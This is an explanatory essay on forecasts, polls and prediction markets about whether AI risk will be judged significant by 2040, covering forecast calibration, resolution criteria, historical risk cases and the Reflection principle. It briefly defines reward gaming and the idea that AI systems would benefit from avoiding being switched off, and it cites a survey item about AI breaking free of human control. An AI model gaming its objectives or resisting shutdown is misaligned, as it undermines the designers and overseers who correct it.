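# Forecasts that AI risk will be judged significant by 2040, and how to tell whether they are calibrated

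## What the forecast says

Metaculus is an online platform where members of the public forecast the probability of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Most of its questions concern things outside the platform, such as elections, unemployment rates and rocket launches, but on 5 November 2018 it opened one about itself: *Will Metaculus predict that artificial intelligence continues to pose a global catastrophic risk by 2040?* The question asks people to forecast what Metaculus forecasters will believe about AI, whereas most AI forecasts are about what the technology will do. In February 2025, the question page (Metaculus, 2018) showed a combined forecast of 85% from 145 people.

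A probability forecast states how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, from 0% to 100%. Someone who gives 85% expects a yes, but also expects a no in about three out of twenty such cases. The answer in 2040 therefore can't prove an 85% forecast right or wrong. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events actually happen, which can only be checked over many forecasts. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the answer. Metaculus will accept forecasts on this question until 1 January 2040 and has scheduled the answer for 12 July 2040, so the first forecasters faced a horizon of more than 21 years. Someone who forecasts in October 2026 still faces a horizon of almost 14 years.

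### The wording and the missing bar

Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine whether a forecast question resolves as yes, no or void. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, they work much like a legal contract, in that forecasters accept in advance that this text will determine their scores. Two people who read the text differently are in effect forecasting different events, and one will lose points without having been wrong about the world.

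The criteria for the 2040 question are missing. The February 2025 copy of the page lacks both the criteria and the author's name, and an older, undated copy breaks off partway through the author's introduction. Neither copy shows who wrote the question or what value a Metaculus forecast must reach to count as a prediction of global catastrophic risk. This is a serious gap, because a threshold of 1% would make it a very different question from a threshold of 50%.

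The introduction starts with machines that already outperform people at narrow tasks such as chess, then moves on to experts who see a significant chance of superintelligence (a system better than people at every relevant intellectual task) within a century. It also links to an earlier item in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, where by June 2026 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI. That item defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in world population within five years. With more than eight billion people alive, that means a net loss of over 800 million. Much of what people fear from AI, such as lost jobs and large cyberattacks, falls well short of this.

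Even the definition may not be binding. Metaculus resolves questions by their resolution criteria and treats the introduction as context, though it acknowledges that resolving some older questions may also require the introduction.

The word "Metaculus" in the title is also ambiguous, because for years the platform computed two figures for each question. The community prediction combined users' forecasts into a single figure. Metaculus described the other, the Metaculus Prediction, as giving more weight to forecasters with better past performance and then "extremising" the result, which means pushing it towards 0% or 100% to offset systematic human biases. The two could differ. In January 2018 Metaculus (2018) ran a question on whether they would come within 5% of each other on that same question, and the answer was no. Their overall error scores were almost identical for questions that resolved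 in 2021, but pushing small probabilities towards zero could still move a forecast from just above a low threshold to just below it.

Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. If the 2040 criteria refer to it, the administrators will have to substitute an equivalent, presumably the community prediction, or void the question.

A question that runs this long has a real chance of ending void, which can happen on Metaculus in two ways. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. Since April 2023, it has marked a question Annulled when the facts are clear but the wording fails to cover them or a key assumption no longer holds. For example, Metaculus (2021) asked when an AI program would become better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, with a closing date at the end of 2299. By June 2026, Metaculus had annulled that question. This is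 only one case, but it shows that an open question with a distant closing date may never reach a yes or a no. Metaculus does not score void questions, so a forecaster has no reason to allow for that outcome, and the 85% is best read as "85%, provided that the question ends in a yes or a no".

### From 145 forecasters to one figure

Each forecaster uses a slider to set a probability and may change it until the question closes. To calculate the community prediction, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. The community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the weight on either side. Metaculus excludes bots by default. Individual errors should partly cancel in the median, unless the whole group leans the same way.

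The Metaculus community prediction is a median, and it can move when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In a small example from Metaculus that ignores the weights, Alex gives 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. When Cedar joins with 20%, it drops to 60%, whereas a simple average would have dropped to 53%. Bailey later withdraws, leaving only 80% and 20%, and the community prediction becomes 50%.

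The community prediction on the 2040 question rose from 74% in an older, undated copy to 85% in February 2025. Forecasters may have grown more confident, but the rise may also reflect new participants. The older copy lists 108 forecasts, which came from at most 108 people, and by February 2025 there were 145 forecasters, so at least 37 people had joined in between. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, which favours these newcomers. The totals don't show how many of the earlier forecasters changed their minds. Under a rule added later, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime, a little over two years in this case, unless the forecaster reaffirms it. Any current figure therefore depends heavily on who has visited the page recently.

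In June 2026, only 145 people had forecast on the 2040 question, compared with about 1,900 on when the first general AI system would appear, according to Metaculus's list of AI questions. A few active members can move a small crowd's forecast more easily, though the forecast may still be right.

The range shown next to the 85%, 65% to 90%, probably covers the middle half of the forecasts and is not a margin of error like those in opinion polls. The FAQ does not explain the range for yes-or-no questions, but Metaculus used the same format for the question about AI forecasters, "2031 (2026 - 2043)", and labelled those three values in a table as the median, lower quartile and upper quartile. If the 2040 range works the same way, a quarter of the forecasts, by weight, were at or below 65% and a quarter were at or above 90%. The range would then show how much the forecasters disagreed, from odds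 of roughly two to one on a yes at 65% to nine to one at 90%, but they could all still be wrong in the same direction.

### What 85% does not mean

The 85% is the probability that Metaculus forecasters will judge AI risk significant by 2040, not the probability of a catastrophe. A forecaster who gives AI a 3% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century could consistently put 95% on the 2040 question if they believe the bar is 1% and expect other forecasters to keep giving similar estimates. Another forecaster who thinks AI is extremely dangerous but expects the rest of Metaculus to lose interest should give a low probability.

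The 85% is the probability that one named group will judge AI risk significant, meaning that the group will rate it above a stated bar at a stated time. It is not the share of people who will be worried in 2040 or the share of forecasters who are worried now. The forecast is about the group's judgement, not about whether the risk is real.

Metaculus asks authors to avoid matters of opinion, but they can still write questions about what a group thought on a given date, because that can be a matter of record. For example, Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed with ...* concerned the statement that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations. The 31 forecasters had a median of 65.6%. The survey result was 69.2%, which decided the question without anyone having to settle whether robots are in fact harmful.

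In that case, though, the forecasters and the survey's respondents were different groups. On the 2040 question they overlap, because the community that makes the forecast will also supply the answer. Metaculus' *Will the median prediction on this question fall in range [1-48]% OR [95-99]%?* is an extreme example. Its 173 participants settled on 99%, which lies inside the range, and so made their own forecast come true. The 2040 question is probably less circular, since the bar presumably applies to forecasts on some other question about catastrophe, but a person who forecasts on both can still slightly affect the result.

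### Persistence and change

The word "continues" in the title presupposes that Metaculus already regarded AI as a global catastrophic risk in 2018. This makes the question a persistence forecast, meaning a forecast that a state already reached will still hold at a later date. The useful evidence for such a forecast is how often groups drop a warning they once took seriously, after how many years, and whether they come back to it. A forecast of change, for instance that some parliament which has never debated AI risk will pass a law about it by 2040, needs evidence about how often and how quickly such thresholds are crossed.

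Both kinds of forecaster usually start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases. The base rate for persistence tends to be high over short periods, because most things change little from one month to the next, and it falls as the period lengthens. It also depends on how far the present state is from the threshold. Metaculus gives the example of a yes-or-no question about whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5% before the period ended, so Metaculus resolved the question as no.

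That example had a strict condition, since a single dip below 5% was enough for a no. The 2040 question may be more lenient. Its closing date suggests one check at the start of 2040, in which case Metaculus forecasters could dismiss the risk in 2031, take it up again in 2036 and still produce a yes. (The older copy has the title without the words "by 2040", so the title alone is poor evidence on the point.)

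Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let the judgement have a 3% chance of lapsing in any year and, once it has lapsed, a 15% chance of returning in any year. Over the 15 years from early 2025 to the start of 2040, the chance that it never lapses is 0.97^15, or about 63%. The chance that it holds at the end, whatever happened in between, is

0.15/0.18 + (0.03/0.18) × 0.82^15,

which is about 84%. The same yearly rates give a figure close to the community prediction under one reading and a figure more than 20 points lower under the other. If the criteria did demand an unbroken run, 85% would imply a yearly chance of lapsing of only about 1.1%, a very stable opinion by any standard.

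Anyone who wants to use the 85% forecast has three questions to answer first. The first is what exactly it predicts, since the result depends on who judges the risk and on the threshold for "significant". The second is how to tell whether 85% is well calibrated when the outcome won't be known for more than a decade. The third is what past changes in public, expert and government opinion suggest about how long such a judgement lasts.

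## Who judges, and by what measure

Nobody can score "AI risk will be judged significant by 2040" as a forecast until its author specifies who judges, by what measure, what level counts as significant, and when the judgment is made. Otherwise, two people who expect exactly the same future might give it 20% and 90%, because one is thinking of laws and the other of worried answers in opinion polls.

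The judge is the group whose opinion counts. Existing forecasts mostly pick the public, AI researchers, forecasters or governments.

The measure is what the group must say or do to count as judging AI risk significant. Salience is the share of people who name AI when pollsters ask an open question about the country's most important problems. Concern is the share who say yes when asked directly whether AI worries them. A stated probability is a number attached to a defined event, such as a 5% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century. People can also endorse an argument without having a number in mind, for example by agreeing that an unsolved safety problem is a reason not to build a certain machine. Action means laws, spending or cancelled projects, and a government can act without any official stating a probability.

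The bar is the level that the measure must reach. It usually includes one threshold for each person and another for the group. A question based on a poll, for example, might count only respondents who answer "very concerned" and require half of all respondents to give that answer. Raising either threshold makes a yes less likely, and question writers can easily specify one and forget the other.

A forecasting question can set the timing in three ways. With "at some time up to 2040", the group has to judge the risk significant only once, even if opinion falls back a month later. With "in 2040", the group has to hold that judgement in that year, which cannot be more probable than holding it at some time up to and including 2040. With "in 2040, looking back", the group assesses an earlier period. People who consider the AI systems of 2040 safe could still conclude that AI development in the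 2020s was reckless, or the reverse.

Forecasters are sometimes unsure what would count as a yes. On the website Manifold, users write questions and bet play money on the answers, and the price of a yes serves as the probability. One question, *By end of 2028, will AI be considered a bigger x risk*, compares how Americans see the risks from AI and climate change. A trader had to ask whether a lead at any point before 2028 would count, or only a lead at the end of that year.

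### Salience and concern

The same voters can look frightened or indifferent depending on the question. The American magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of all respondents, left AI out of their top two.

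The gap is even wider between polls with different questions. Quinnipiac University (2026) found 80% of Americans very or somewhat concerned about AI. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for 2026, computers and technology stand at 1%, even though respondents may name several problems. The Quinnipiac figure covers every kind of worry about AI, including cheating at school and lost jobs, so it doesn't measure how many people fear a catastrophe. But even a much narrower question about concern would leave most of the gap, because a respondent can be very concerned about AI, inflation, crime and war all at once.

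An open question does force a choice, and the choice depends on more than how much people care. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates an issue's importance from the degree to which it is a problem. Importance is the weight that a voter gives to the issue when judging politicians. The issue is a problem to the extent that policy, or the state of the world, differs from what the voter wants. In the simplest version of his model, voter *i* scores each issue *j* as

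IP_ij = b_ij × |S_ij − Q_j|,

where b is the weight, S is what the voter wants and Q is what the voter gets. The voter then names the issue with the highest score.

Suppose a voter's score for each issue is its weight multiplied by the gap between what the voter wants and what they see. The economy has a weight of 0.3 and a gap of 5, for a score of 1.5. AI has a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 6, for a score of 1.2, so the voter tells the pollster "the economy". After a recovery, the economic gap shrinks to 3 and the score to 0.9, and the same voter now says "AI" without having changed their mind about AI. A year later, a war could replace AI as the answer. Consistent with this, Wlezien found in Gallup data from 1973 to 2000 that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps. In *Distinguishing between most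 important problems and issues*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that there was still no good measure of importance.

Salience also depends on how the pollster words the question, which matters for any threat that is global and mostly in the future. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 American adults one of four questions in September 2009. When asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. It reached 25% when the question asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted to stop it. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10% across the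 four wordings. A telephone survey two months later produced a similar increase in mentions of global warming or the environment, from 2% to 21%.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment for AI, but AI catastrophe is the same kind of threat, so the traditional question probably undercounts concern about it for the same reason. Whether a forecast that at least 10% of Americans will name AI in 2040 comes true could therefore depend entirely on which question pollsters ask.

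Some forecasters have tried to predict salience directly. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, they estimate the share who will name either as the most important problem in January 2028. One copy of the question, with 96 forecasters, shows 11.7%, and another, with 136, shows 19.3%. Even the lower figure would be roughly a tenfold rise. The question sets no threshold, so its author didn't have to choose an arbitrary one, and readers can apply their own afterwards.

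### When will top AI researchers agree?

In July 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, forecast when a much more demanding judge, a majority of AGI researchers, would agree with safety concerns. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Ought, an organisation then studying how people can delegate parts of their reasoning, ran a small competition around the question, and the result is one of the most carefully specified forecasts of this kind.

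The question imagines that Shah interviews every top AI researcher once a year. "Top" means the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. After each conversation he answers yes or no to three questions:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of those concerns remains unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone has solved it?

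He then divides the number of people with three yeses by the number with a yes to question 1. The bar is one half.

For question 2, Shah would have looked for an understanding of three ideas in 2020. Reward gaming is when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Instrumental convergence is the argument that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The challenges of value learning are the difficulties in getting a machine to work out what people want. He would not have asked about some more disputed ideas, so the test would change as the safety community's views changed.

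The result depends heavily on who is counted in the denominator. Say that 900 of the 2,000 work on something related to AGI, 500 of those understand the concerns, and 400 of the 500 agree with at least one. The fraction is 400/900, or 44%, so the answer is no. Dividing by only the people who understand would give 80%. One entrant made this mistake. Working from a list of the 20 most cited AI researchers, the entrant judged that about nine might qualify and seven of those would agree. The entrant therefore gave a 65% chance that the majority would exist within a couple of years. After rereading the formula, the entrant put the current fraction at about a third, or a quarter after allowing for less worried researchers in industry.

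The answer to Question 3 also depends on what counts as building superintelligent AGI, which a commenter asked about. If any work that advances AGI counts, almost nobody could agree without admitting to being irresponsible already. If only the last stage of training a finished system counts, well over half might agree immediately, which would clear the bar. Shah replied that he had something like the last stage in mind.

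Shah spent about 30 minutes on his first forecast. His median estimate was that machines would reach roughly human-level reasoning in about 20 years. He thought a "warning shot", meaning an alarming failure or demonstration, would probably come a few years earlier, and that agreement would then spread among researchers over one to ten years. This put his median date at about 2040, assuming a majority of researchers ever agreed.

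Shah put about 35% on researchers reaching consensus on AI risk in the 20 years to 2040, 30% on the period from then to 2100, and 35% on "after 2100". Ought counted "never" in that last category, whether the reason was that AI had killed everyone or that it had turned out to be harmless. "Never" received 25%, with 10% for a future without any significant warning shot before superintelligence and 15% for one in which too few researchers changed their minds or consensus took forever. The remaining 10% covered AGI or the warning shots arriving only after 2100, or the safety community disappearing first.

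After reading the comments, he raised the probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%, which left 57% for the time in between. Ought described the new forecast as slightly more optimistic and more uncertain, but did not include a separate figure for 2040 in its summary.

In the most useful comments, entrants disagreed more about who belonged to the group of judges than about anyone's opinions. One entrant pointed out that researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards, had often encountered the safety arguments, while researchers in language and vision had not. Among the 100 most cited language researchers, this entrant recognised only one as probably sympathetic. Shah accepted the point because he counted much of that work as related to AGI, and he lowered his probability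 for the next five to ten years. Others thought that a majority might already exist, since "AGI researchers" excludes many of the best-known sceptics.

Entrants in the competition won by predicting what Shah would think, regardless of their own views, and one complained that others were neglecting the difference. The winner, Ethan Perez, adjusted Shah's original probabilities to produce his entry. Although he could see Shah's reasoning, he cut the probability of "after 2100" by a tenth, whereas Shah raised it.

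### Why 35% and 85% can both be right

Shah's 35% and the 85% on Metaculus both refer to 2040, and someone could hold both without contradiction. Metaculus forecasters only have to keep an opinion they apparently already held in 2018, whereas the researchers in Shah's forecast have to change their minds in large numbers. He thought they started so far from agreement that he gave a 0.1% chance to a majority existing in 2020.

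The standards for a yes also differ widely. If the unknown threshold on Metaculus is low, a forecaster can help produce a yes by entering a small probability of catastrophe. To count towards a yes for Shah, a researcher has to understand technical arguments and then accept a conclusion that would restrict their own field. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks the work should go ahead anyway could count towards a yes on Metaculus but would count as a no for Shah.

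Timing slightly narrows the gap. Shah asked when the fraction would first reach one half, so a majority that formed in 2032 and dissolved in 2035 would count. The Metaculus question seems to require the judgement to hold at the start of 2040. If Shah had asked only about that date, his figure would have been the same or lower.

Shah's 35% is also one person's forecast from 2020, shortly after the release of the language model GPT-3, whereas the 85% is a crowd's forecast from early 2025. His figure is therefore a poor guide to what he or anyone else would say today, but it is still good evidence of how much a strict judge and a high standard can lower a probability.

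### A top-five issue, or as big as abortion

Changing only the measure can have a similar effect. Richard Ren and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), both expect very rapid AI progress. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 45% chance that AI or automation would be among the top five issues for American voters before the 2028 election. They gave an 85% chance that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion by the end of 2028. In both cases the judge is the American electorate, or at least American politics, and the deadlines are weeks apart.

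AI would have to overtake nearly every other issue to enter the top five, since Ren and Khoja rank it around 30th. To match abortion, it has to catch only one issue, and a fall in concern about abortion could also close the gap. By 2026 the two were already level at 1% in Gallup's open question because so few people named either, but few observers would say this settled which issue was bigger in American politics.

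Ren and Khoja adapted many of their questions from Manifold, where the odds that AI will be as big an issue as abortion depend on the measure. In November 2025, Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* listed three related markets for 2028. Traders gave AI a 70% chance of being as big as abortion as judged by the market's author, 61% by funding and 57% by rank in Gallup's poll. A copy of the page from February 2026 listed 80% by the author's judgment and 67% by Gallup rank. Both prices had risen ten points, so the gap between them was still 13 points.

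The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the market *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* and will judge it himself. He will weigh how much people discuss each issue in elections, how much money goes to interest groups and how much of the "political conversation" each takes up, but he hasn't said how he will combine them. In December 2025, when the price was 77%, traders were discussing his blog remark that, if one took a certain survey seriously, AI was already the bigger issue and his own 2023 forecast of 20% had failed. One trader objected that the survey had offered AI as an option, and that perhaps 1% of people would mention it unprompted. Another answered that Alexander's understanding was what counted.

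That answer was correct. Traders in this market have to forecast Alexander's judgment as well as the electorate. *Markets by Scott Alexander* listed the price at 92%, with 2,680 traders, by June 2026. Some of the rise may reflect AI's growing place in politics and some may reflect his remark, but the price doesn't show how much each contributed.

The top-five market has a clearer rule, because it uses Gallup's ranking of issues by the share of people who call each one extremely or very important. That question is prompted, so a yes would not show high salience as the open question measures it. A yes also would not show that voters fear a catastrophe, since the market counts job losses and autonomous weapons too. One copy of the Manifold page shows 64% with 52 traders, and another shows 73% with 56. With so few traders, the nine-point move may mean only that one or two of them placed a large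 bet.

### Markets that wait for someone's opinion

Other Manifold markets are closer to the 2040 claim because they are about whether people will take the danger itself seriously. One of them, *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously*, runs to the end of 2026. "Xrisk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. A copy of the market page from November 2025 shows a 23% probability, with 43 traders.

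The author, who writes as tailcalled, warned that the resolution would be "opinionated" and listed conditions that a yes would probably require. Leading AI companies would have to treat existential risk as a central concern, for instance by having research teams that work on it. Someone would have to be making progress on stopping a lone actor from building dangerous AI, perhaps through an international organisation. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, would have to change his mind or lose his influence at Facebook. Companies and governments would have to take seriously the possibility that trial and error will fail, because a first mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

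Most of these conditions concern action, but LeCun could satisfy his by changing jobs, which would not be evidence that anyone had become more worried.

The author addresses one problem that other questions ignore. If he comes to think that AI is more or less dangerous than he believed when he wrote the question, he will try to judge by the level of risk implied in his original criteria. The market could therefore still resolve yes if safety researchers persuaded him that the danger is worse than he thought, but it would resolve no if they showed him a severe gap in the criteria themselves. Traders have to predict whether he will treat an argument as evidence of greater danger or as a gap in his criteria.

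When a forecast is to be judged at a distant date, it is also unclear who will be there to judge it. In a copy from January 2025, a list beside Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025* shows a 75% chance of a general consensus among experts in 2050 that the concern over AI risk in the 2020s was justified. "Experts", "consensus" and "justified" can each mean several things. An expert might consider the concern justified because a disaster happened, or because a 5% chance of one was reason enough to worry.

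Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* asks for a number instead of using the word "justified". Its creator promises to poll philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and superintelligences. They will be asked what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing human extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The price was 38% in September 2025. That is best read as the traders' estimate of the experts' answer, whereas the 75% for 2050 is the chance of a yes. The lower figure therefore doesn't imply that experts in 2100 will be less worried than experts in 2050.

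Only 17 people had traded on the market, for a total of 388 units of play money. Traders who are right will have to wait until 2100 for their winnings unless they can sell earlier, so they have little reason to correct a wrong price. One trader asked what would happen if the market's author died before 2100, and the author replied that whoever was in charge should repeat the poll as closely as possible.

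Ren and Khoja set a more precise bar for a similar question. They gave an 80% chance that by 2060 historians would reach a consensus that, given the state of the world in 2025, humanity had faced a more than 33% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2055. They define a catastrophe as the death of more than 95% of the people alive in 2025. A consensus among AI historians also counts, if they have become better than human historians and the accepted standard in the field.

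Clear rules don't guarantee a well-tested forecast either. *Public opinion, late 2025* depended on one question in a survey by the polling company Ipsos, about whether an AI-based defence system might break free of human control and threaten humanity. In 2024, an average of 60% across countries had called this a very or somewhat real threat, and traders bet on whether the 2025 figure would be higher. The rules specified the judge, the measure, the threshold and the timing, but the market's 71% probability came from only four traders. Alexander's market has thousands of traders but a vague rule. Few of these markets offer both a precise question and a probability tested by many traders.

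### The 2040 claim for each judge

Each of the four judges needs a separate version of the claim. The levels below are illustrative and could reasonably be higher or lower, but each version leaves little to argue about in 2040.

For the public, a forecast based on concern could read: "In the first national poll of 2040 that asks the question, at least half of US adults say they are very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race." YouGov already asks about this concern in these terms, so the result could be compared with earlier answers. A forecast based on salience could read: "In Gallup's 2040 polls, an average of at least 5% of US adults name AI or technology, unprompted, as the country's most important problem." Based on evidence from 2026, the concern forecast could easily come true while the salience forecast failed.

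Shah's question about AI researchers needs a procedure that doesn't depend on one man's interviews: "In a survey in 2040 of a random sample from the 1,000 best-paid and 1,000 most cited AI researchers, at least half of those whose work relates to AGI pass a short test on the main safety concerns and agree that nobody should complete the training of a superintelligent system until at least one named concern has been solved." The survey would have to fix its list of concerns in advance, or the standard would change with whichever concerns were fashionable.

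For forecasters, the claim could read "On 1 January 2040, the Metaculus community prediction gives at least 5% to AI causing a fall of 10% or more in world population, within a period of five years or less, before 2100." This sets the threshold missing from the surviving copies of the Metaculus question. It also gives an end date, without which forecasters in 2040 could reasonably lower their figures just because less of the century was left.

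Governments' judgments are the hardest to measure, because a government can call a risk significant without acting on it. In Manifold's *Which famous people will name AI as an existential threat before 2026*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, counted as a yes for raising the possibility that AI could drive humanity to extinction, although one trader noted that she hadn't necessarily called it an existential risk. By that standard, many governments have already judged the risk significant. A stricter forecasting question would require action: "On 31 December 2040, at least ten G20 countries have a law in force that obliges AI developers to assess whether their systems could cause mass deaths, and to withhold those that fail a stated test." The question would still need a definition of "mass deaths", since legislators are unlikely to adopt Metaculus's figure of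 10% of the world's population.

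## What a future judgement says about the risk itself

Any of these claims about 2040 could turn out true or false whether or not AI was ever dangerous. Learning that well-informed people will probably be worried in 2040 can still be a reason to worry today, though usually a weaker one than it sounds, and simple mathematics limits how strong it can be.

### Real or not, judged or not

In this section, a risk is real if serious harm had a substantial chance of happening unless somebody acted. A real risk may not lead to harm, because people may act in time or get lucky. A group can judge a risk significant or insignificant, whether or not it is real, and history has an example of each of the four combinations.

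The thinning of the ozone layer was real, and governments judged it significant. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of these gases.

Leaded petrol was a real danger that officials dismissed. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting it, and for decades afterwards car exhausts spread lead, which damages children's brains.

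The US government made the opposite mistake with swine flu. After an outbreak at an army base in 1976, it vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The outbreak had died out months before the first injections, so the vaccine can't explain why there was no pandemic. Even in this case, the judgement that the risk was "not real" relies on hindsight, since officials that spring had some reason to fear a pandemic.

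Dangers that weren't real and that nobody took seriously leave few records. One possible example is from 1945, when physicists wondered whether the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Enrico Fermi made a mischievous bet about it, but Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible.

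### The year-2000 bug

Some cases are hard to classify even decades later. In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies judged this "Y2K" bug significant. They spent about US$300 billion preparing for it, according to an estimate in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Very little then went wrong. The most serious failure listed in The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* put an American spy satellite out of action for a few days.

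People immediately disagreed about what this meant. Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* describes some who praised the effort to prevent a disaster and others who called the whole thing hype and corporate greed.

Martyn Thomas (2017), a software engineer who had helped Heathrow Airport to prepare, argued in a lecture that the danger was real. He cited research from 1997 in which about 5% of embedded systems (the small computers inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment) failed tests of whether they could handle the year 2000, as did 50% to 80% of the more sophisticated ones. The world had around seven billion embedded systems, so a 5% failure rate would mean 350 million failures. These figures show that the fault was common, but they are weaker evidence of harm, because a device can fail a date test by printing the wrong year and still work otherwise.

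The economist John Quiggin, by contrast, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the spending had been unproductive or misdirected. He accepted that the work had prevented some minor problems, but Quiggin (2005) argued that the evidence available by early 1999 already justified a cheaper policy of "fix on failure", which means repairing systems when they break. Part of that evidence came from a forecast by the consultancy Gartner, which had suggested that around 30% of failures would occur before 2000, because computers would already be making calculations about later dates (Quiggin, *Y2K*). As 1999 went on without a serious incident, the sceptics concluded that even the unprepared would be fine.

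Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't may not settle the dispute. The Irish Times article points out that Russia, China and some small African countries spent little and had few problems. But according to The Conversation's article, software companies sent their fixes all over the world, which protected customers who had done nothing themselves. If so, the unprepared countries were not a proper comparison group. They may also have depended less on computers.

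Robin Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compared the spending to fire insurance. He thought the real risk had always been many faults in business systems, and that the press had invented the predictions of falling aircraft. This narrows his disagreement with Quiggin, who also expected faults and mainly doubted that preventing them was worth the price. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs. Andrew (2000), in *Millennium bug*, wrote within the year that it was very difficult to say how narrow the escape had been, and it isn't much easier now.

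Someone who predicted in 1990 that governments would judge the Y2K bug significant by 1999 would have been right on both Thomas's account and Quiggin's, so the forecast's success would not have been evidence for one account over the other.

### From a later judgement to a present one

There is nevertheless a respectable argument for treating a forecast of future concern as evidence of danger:

1. Informed people in 2040 will probably judge AI risk significant.
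2. They will know more about AI than people know now.
3. If people who know more will probably judge a risk significant, people who know less should judge it significant already.
4. Therefore people should judge AI risk significant now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument about his own forecast in a 2023 essay. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of about 8% if such AI were built. But he expected to be much more frightened than that if he actually faced it, and he argued that he should already believe what he expected to believe then. He concluded that his 5% had been too low.

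The third premise rests on a principle that Bas van Fraassen called Reflection and defended in the paper *Belief and the Will* (1984). Write P₀(A) for the probability that someone gives to A today, and P₁(A) for the probability that they will give to it later. Reflection requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

If you suppose that your later probability for A will be r, then on that supposition your probability today should also be r. This treats your later self as an expert. Usually you don't know what your later probability will be, so today's should equal its expected value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next AI model will be alarmingly clever. They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability of doom today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

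Van Fraassen's original defence was a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Take someone who says today that the chance of doom would be only 20% if the model is clever, although they know that they would in fact say 50% after seeing it. A bookmaker buys from them, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 in case of doom, on condition that the deal is off if the model disappoints. If the model is clever, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for $50, which the person by then considers fair, and makes $30. A side bet covers the other outcome. The bookmaker pays $6 if the model is clever and receives $24 if it isn't, which is fair to someone who gives 80% to its being clever. Either way, the bookmaker ends up with $24. (The imaginary market ignores the problem of collecting on doom.)

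Later, in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) stopped relying on bets and used an example about weather forecasting. At six in the evening, a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but his own manual implies that any possible overnight data will bring the figure below 20% by morning. Something is plainly wrong with the evening forecast. Van Fraassen drew from this a weaker rule, that today's opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might come to hold.

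Both rules allow a predictable change of mind. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign after one mile telling you so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. You can therefore be fairly sure that you will become more worried, even when the risk is low.

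So the third premise is too strong, but a weaker version holds. If someone assigns probability p to a trusted later self putting the risk at b or more, their own estimate today can't be lower than p × b. With p at 85% and b at 5%, the minimum is 4.25%, slightly below b. With b at 1%, it is only 0.85%.

This tightly constrains people who consider the risk tiny. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% today can give at most a 2% chance to later holding an estimate of 5% or more, because 2% × 5% is already 0.1%. Carlsmith's version of the rule is that the chance of your probability multiplying by x should never exceed one in x. A sceptic at 0.1% who accepts the 85% forecast, with 5% as the threshold for significant risk, has to raise their own estimate or explain why the judges of 2040 don't deserve that much trust.

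### Reasons to distrust the later judges

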